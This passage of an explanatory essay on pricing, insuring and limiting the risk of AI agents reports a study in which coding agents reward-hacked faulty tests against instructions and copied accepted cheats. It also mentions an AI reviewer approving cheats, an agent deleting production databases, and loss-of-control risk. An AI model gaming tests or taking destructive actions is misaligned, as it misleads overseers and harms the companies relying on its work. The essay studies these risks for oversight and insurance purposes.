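| Independent failures | $50,000 | $150,000 | $173,000 |
| All fail together | $50,000 | $0 | $1 million |

A price based on the 95% level would be zero in the second case, because the $50 million loss happens on fewer than 5% of days. The average of the worst days includes that loss, but at $1 million it is still far below the $50 million the company would lose on such a day.

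Most real cases lie between these extremes. Correlation between failures widens the spread of losses, and it does so by the same formula by which it makes audits of whole trajectories less precise. For 1,000 actions, a correlation of 0.01 makes the standard deviation of the total loss 3.3 times as large as it would be if failures were independent.

Correlation also weakens the evidence from clean checks. If all the irreversible actions in a day fail together or not at all, 1,000 clean results from that day count as only one observation. After a year without a bad day, the 95% upper bound on the daily chance of a bad day is still 0.8%. At that bound, the expected loss is about $410,000 a day.

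### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also fail together because they copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail, along with instructions not to write code specially to pass the tests and to report if it couldn't complete the task.

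When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In other experiments, agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

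These rates can be used to estimate how copying affects the spread of losses. Suppose 16 of the invoicing company's agents share a record, and skipping a fraud check costs $200. The first agent skips the check with probability 7%. If it does and the system accepts the work, each of the other 15 skips it with probability 94%, and otherwise with probability 4%. Compare this with 16 independent agents that skip checks equally often overall:

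| | Average loss per team | Standard deviation | Chance of ten or more skipped checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | $323 | $241 | About 1 in 2 million |
| Agents that copy | $323 | $756 | 7% |

Copying roughly triples the standard deviation. If the company's 5,000 daily trajectories came from separate teams of 16, their total loss would vary as much, relative to its mean, as that of about 500 independent ones. If all the agents shared one record, there would be no separate teams to average over.

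Copying also raises the value of an early check. In this example, an accepted first violation leads to about 13.5 more, so stopping it before acceptance saves $2,900 instead of $200. Stopping it later saves less. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated. Vaid didn't test whether removing rejected work from the record would reduce cheating.

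Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In unlabelled teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The size of the effect will vary between companies. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the conditions Vaid gave it. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so honest agents could not pass. None of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on a second problem. The 7%, 94% and 4% come from different experiments, so the calculation only illustrates how copying can widen the spread.

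### What to do with the price

Suppose the price of an unchecked irreversible payment is $100, a $50 expected loss plus a $50 margin, and automating the payment saves the company $30. The company should block the automatic payment and have a person make it, unless it can lower the price.

A delay might be enough. If holding payments for a day lets the company stop 80% of the bad ones, the price of an unchecked payment falls to $20, and the delay is worthwhile if it costs less than $10 per payment. The company could also run a thorough check if that costs less than the loss it would prevent.

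Making the action reversible can help even more. If the company can recall a payment for a week, a mistake might cost $200 instead of $50,000, and the price falls to 40 cents. Deletions can be made reversible too. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted production databases at PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. No person could have stepped in that quickly, but delaying deletions by a day would have left time to cancel them. A company shouldn't assume it can always undo an action, though. Partnership on AI describes actions through other companies' services as only conditionally reversible.

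The company can also charge each department for the residual risk of its agents. A department that is charged $100 for each irreversible payment and 40 cents for each recallable one has a good reason to switch to recallable payments. Whoever chooses the agent's tools and permissions has to pay the charge.

The company can hold a reserve against the remaining risk. If failures are independent, losses over a year will stay fairly close to their average. But if all the irreversible actions can fail together, the company needs $50 million to cover a single bad day. Financing that reserve at 10% a year adds about $13,700 a day to the price. Even that may not be enough, because if one day in a thousand is bad, there is a 5% chance of two or more bad days in the same year.

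### What insurers cover

Insurance spreads losses over many companies, which works best when they don't all lose money at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from July 2026 by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), proposes this formula for a premium:

severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading ÷ (1 − profit margin).

Exposure is how much the customer uses its agents. The accumulation loading covers losses that hit many customers at once. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents and so has an interest in the market's growth.

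This example applies the formula to the invoicing company, using invented factors. Each bad irreversible action costs $50,000. If 0.1% of irreversible actions are bad and checks miss a tenth of those, each action has a 0.01% chance of causing a loss. With 365,000 irreversible actions a year, the expected annual loss is $1.825 million. A 25% discount for good safeguards, a sector factor of 1.2, an accumulation loading of 1.5 and a 10% profit margin bring the premium to $2.74 million.

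Multiplying by a loading accounts poorly for correlated losses because it makes the charge for them proportional to the average loss. An insurer with 1,000 such customers on the same model could face claims of $50 billion in one day, even if the average loss is small. An added charge based on that maximum would probably work better. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so insurers can't easily find customers whose agents fail independently.

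Insurers have little data on the other factors either. Trout and colleagues note that public incident databases rarely, if ever, include the cost in dollars. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI. The survey counted professionals rather than policies, so it doesn't show how often claims occur.

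Trout and colleagues suggest estimating the probability from tests of the customer's own system and the severity from deliberate attempts to break it. AIUC already does something similar. According to Fortune (2025), it audits agents against its own standard and sells liability cover priced by how safe the system is. Such tests describe the current agent better than past claims do, but they have the same problems as simulated deployment, which once underestimated a kind of misbehaviour 21-fold. A premium based on that estimate would have been too low by the same factor.

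Many existing policies don't mention AI, so whether they cover a loss is open to dispute. Some insurers have started to exclude it. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's own summary:

| Form | What it excludes if it arises from generative AI |
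|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

The forms, as Trout and colleagues quote them, define generative AI as a learning system that can create "content or responses", including code. This definition doesn't distinguish a chatbot that drafts an email from an agent that sends money. In 2025 Berkley, another insurer, went further with what it calls an absolute exclusion, for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. The exclusion applies to almost any use of AI, as well as to a failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

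In July 2026, Verisk didn't yet know how many insurers were adopting its forms. Cyber insurers seem less inclined to exclude AI. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that most were clarifying how their existing wording applies. QBE said its cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, and Beazley said it was developing new cover.

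These policies could all fail to cover the invoicing company's main risk. If its agent pays the wrong account, there may be no injury or damaged property for a general liability policy to cover. There may be no cyberattack either, because the agent used access the company gave it. Claims Journal reports that some insurers may classify a costly decision as a non-cyber event if the agent was working as designed.

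Specialist policies fill part of this gap, with limits of up to $50 million according to Trout and colleagues. The company would lose that much if every irreversible action on one day went wrong. Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million in October 2026, plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad calls and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Such an insurer pays for its monitor's misses, so it has a reason to measure them.

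However, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude, for now, losses caused by failures of the underlying model, because those could affect many customers at once. The company would then be insured against independent mistakes, which it could largely cover from a reserve, but not against all its agents failing at once. Applying the exclusion also requires detailed logs to establish whether the model or the company's own software caused the loss.

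### Limits based on unobserved risk

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose that an agent may take an action only if its capacity to act correctly exceeds a bound on the risk that the overseer can't observe directly. Their rule allows action x if

S(x) ≥ U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x) + ε.

S is the capacity estimated from the agent's past behaviour. U measures how far its recent behaviour has drifted from normal. SB measures whether decisions differ systematically between groups of people. RG covers risks that appear only in a sequence of actions, and ε is a safety margin.

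Marín and Chaudhary give the example of five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination. Each looks normal alone, but together they may be an attempt to stay below a reporting limit. Suppose, using invented values, that S is 0.8, U is 0.1, SB is 0.05 and ε is 0.1. For the first transfer, RG is 0.1, so the right-hand side is 0.35, which is less than S, and the system allows it. By the fifth, RG has risen to 0.6, so the right-hand side is 0.85, which is more than S, and the system blocks the transfer.

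The rule has the advantage that lack of evidence can count against an action, whereas an ordinary permission system only checks whether the agent is allowed to use the tool. Later stages of the system can also tighten a decision but never relax it, so an attacker can't get a later stage to allow an action that an earlier one blocked.

But the bound has no stated confidence. Marín and Chaudhary call the rule a design principle, have not yet tested it empirically, and acknowledge that some failures, such as certain forms of deception by the agent, may need additional terms. They say they prefer false alarms to missed violations, but their rewards for tuning one threshold penalise a false positive twice as heavily as a false negative. If those labels have their usual meaning, the tuning would favour missed violations over false alarms. The rule also has no explicit term for the size of the loss,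 so it would treat a $5 payment and a $50,000 payment the same way if their scores were the same.

Putting both sides in dollars fixes the last problem. If the company can afford an expected loss of C a day and the upper bound on the failure rate is p̄, it can allow at most

C/(p̄L)

unchecked actions that would each cost L if bad. With C = $100,000 and L = $50,000, the limit grows as clean checks accumulate:

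| Clean checks of irreversible actions | Upper bound on failure rate | Unchecked irreversible actions allowed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 14 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 67 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 668 |

This limits the expected loss but not the loss on a single day. If the company can't survive losing more than $100,000 at once and its agents could all fail together, it should allow only two such actions a day, no matter how many checks have found no problems.

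### Harms with no record to price from

Pricing an unchecked action requires estimating the probability and size of the loss it could cause, but for the worst outcomes there may be no good estimate of either. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) considers AI agents that work inside the company that develops them. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

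The usual way to estimate such a risk is to break it into steps, give each step a probability and combine them. Carlucci and colleagues argue that every part of this fails for loss of control, because there is no agreed list of steps, no catastrophic case has happened, and tests of whether models would attempt it are too immature to provide the probabilities. Tail forecasts don't solve this, since they extrapolate from milder, measurable versions of a failure.

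The absence of past catastrophes is very weak evidence that the risk is low. Four years of widespread agent use without a catastrophe would put the 95% upper bound on its yearly probability at 53%, even if the agents had not changed in that time. A prior can lower that bound, but then the prior determines the price. If the loss were $10 trillion, the expected loss per year would be $10 million at a yearly probability of one in a million and $100 billion at 1%.

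Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about pricing rare disasters. They point out that early insurers of nuclear power had almost no accidents to learn from, yet estimated one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years. A government report from the same period estimated one in 20,000, but a later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. But the insurers could send engineers to inspect reactors, and reactor designs change much more slowly than AI models. The two estimates also differed by a factor of 50, which shows how much experts can disagree before there is a record of accidents.

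Even an accurate price might not change a developer's behaviour. A company with $10 million in assets can lose only $10 million, so it has little financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion disaster from a $1 trillion one. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for catastrophes above $50 billion. They suggest that AI developers insure one another against those catastrophes through a jointly owned fund, as nuclear operators do, and that governments cover the largest losses. They accept that no institution can insure against human extinction.

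If a harm can't be priced, an overseer can still limit what the agents are able to do and check that the limits work. Carlucci and colleagues take this approach and examine who has authority over each safeguard and how that person would learn that it had failed. They found that developers' published safety frameworks and related documents name an authority that can expand an AI system's deployment, but none that can reduce it. Someone may have that power in practice, but an outsider can't confirm it. An overseer can ask who has the power to reduce deployment, and for evidence that the person can act quickly enough, without first agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe.
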